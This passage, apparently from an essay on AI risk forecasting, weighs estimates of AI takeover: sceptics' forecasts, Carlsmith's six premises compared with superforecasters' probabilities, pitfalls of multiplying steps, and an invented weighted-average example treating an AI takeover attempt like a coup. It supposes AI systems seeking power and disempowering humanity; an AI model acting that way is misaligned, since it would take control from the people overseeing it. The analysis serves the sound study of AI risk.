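This is a reason to distrust a date like 2450. If AI becomes far more capable than people within decades, some of the risk that sceptics spread over a thousand years falls in this century, and their figure of 0.12 percent may be too low. Their assumption that the world changes slowly has been inaccurate for AI so far.

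The speed of progress is much weaker evidence about whether a takeover attempt would succeed. Test results measure what AI can do when people want it to succeed, and a forecaster who mispredicts them could still be right that armies are hard to defeat. The sceptics in the 2023 study already gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in most economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group did. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. Similarly, in an earlier tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters and experts often agreed about AI's near future but not about extinction.

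### Carlsmith's six premises

A different way to reach an estimate is to break the path to catastrophe into steps and judge each one. The best-known example is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which gives six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters judge the same premises:

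| What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
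| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith has since raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The last premise is partly a moral judgement about how bad the loss of power would be, and if the first five premises are true, a takeover has happened even if the last one is false. Multiplying the probabilities of those five gives about 5 percent with Carlsmith's original numbers and 0.5 percent with the superforecasters' numbers.

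These superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that powerful AI would arrive by 2070 and that it would be hard to make safe, so their lower overall estimate can't be the result of expecting slower progress. They mostly disagreed with Carlsmith about how much damage misaligned AI would do and whether people could contain it.

The fifth premise is the closest to a chance of success. Carlsmith notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so losses on that scale fall far short of the defeat of humanity. People might also respond to each failure with recalls, laws or bans, much as some countries built fewer reactors after nuclear accidents. But Carlsmith thinks that if AI had already done so much damage, people must have responded inadequately to earlier warnings, and competition might still push companies to take risks. He bases his estimate of 40 percent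 on judgement rather than a reference class.

Neither 40 percent nor 5 percent is a success rate per attempt, because the premise covers all misaligned power-seeking up to 2070, by any number of AIs. If ten independent attempts each had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 40 percent, so Carlsmith's figure is compatible with a world in which nearly every attempt fails. If the total chance were 5 percent, each of the ten attempts would have a chance of only about 0.5 percent.

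### Problems with multiplying steps

Breaking a forecast into steps can make the final probability too low. Carlsmith mentions that it is hard to fully imagine a world where the earlier premises have come true, so people may treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also avoid giving any step a very high probability, so that each extra step lowers the estimate. And a catastrophe could happen in a way that doesn't fit all six premises.

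The superforecasters' answers may show the second problem. Multiplying their six probabilities gives 0.2 percent, but when they directly judged the chance that all six premises were true, they put it at 1 percent. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises and still got about 5 percent, though he admits he was already used to his original numbers. With the lowest and highest values he found plausible for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

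*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to asking what has to go wrong. One could instead ask what has to go right before a catastrophe becomes extremely unlikely. If each of six things has a 60 percent chance, the chance that all six happen is about 5 percent. That figure is the chance of disaster if disaster requires all six, but the chance of safety if safety does. People dispute which description fits better, and they can't settle it by arithmetic.

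Carlsmith also has doubts in the other direction. He suspects that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he knows that most of the people he discusses the subject with are unusually worried about it. He calls these "outside view" doubts, though in Kokotajlo's terms they are a distrust of strange claims and a correction for bias. Neither comes with a success rate, so Carlsmith could only adjust his numbers intuitively.

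### An illustration with two classes

A weighted average makes the choice of class explicit. In this invented example, one class has a success rate of 30 percent, close to that of combat officers who launch coups. The other has a success rate of 90 percent, which reflects the view that a superintelligence would beat people almost as reliably as a chess program beats an amateur. Each class is weighted by the chance that it is the right guide to a single attempt.

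A forecaster who gives the first class a weight of 70 percent and the second 30 percent gets

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48

With weights of 95 and 5 percent, the result is

0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.33

The two forecasters agree about both success rates but reach estimates of 48 and 33 percent because they weight the classes differently. More data on coups could correct the 30 percent figure but would help little in choosing the weights, which depend on how much intelligence matters and how far ahead the AI is. The second class would deserve much less weight for today's AI agents than for a superintelligence.

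The second class already includes the AI's greater ability, so multiplying its odds for intelligence would count that advantage twice. A forecaster could instead multiply the first class's odds. A multiplier of 5 would raise 30 percent to 68 percent, but the second class should then get less weight, since it was included partly to account for the AI's greater ability.

The second class matters most to people who think ambitious plans almost never work. If the first class had a success rate of 1 percent, the two sets of weights would give estimates of 28 and 5.5 percent. In the lower estimate, 4.5 of the 5.5 percentage points come from the second class, which the forecaster thinks is very probably the wrong one.
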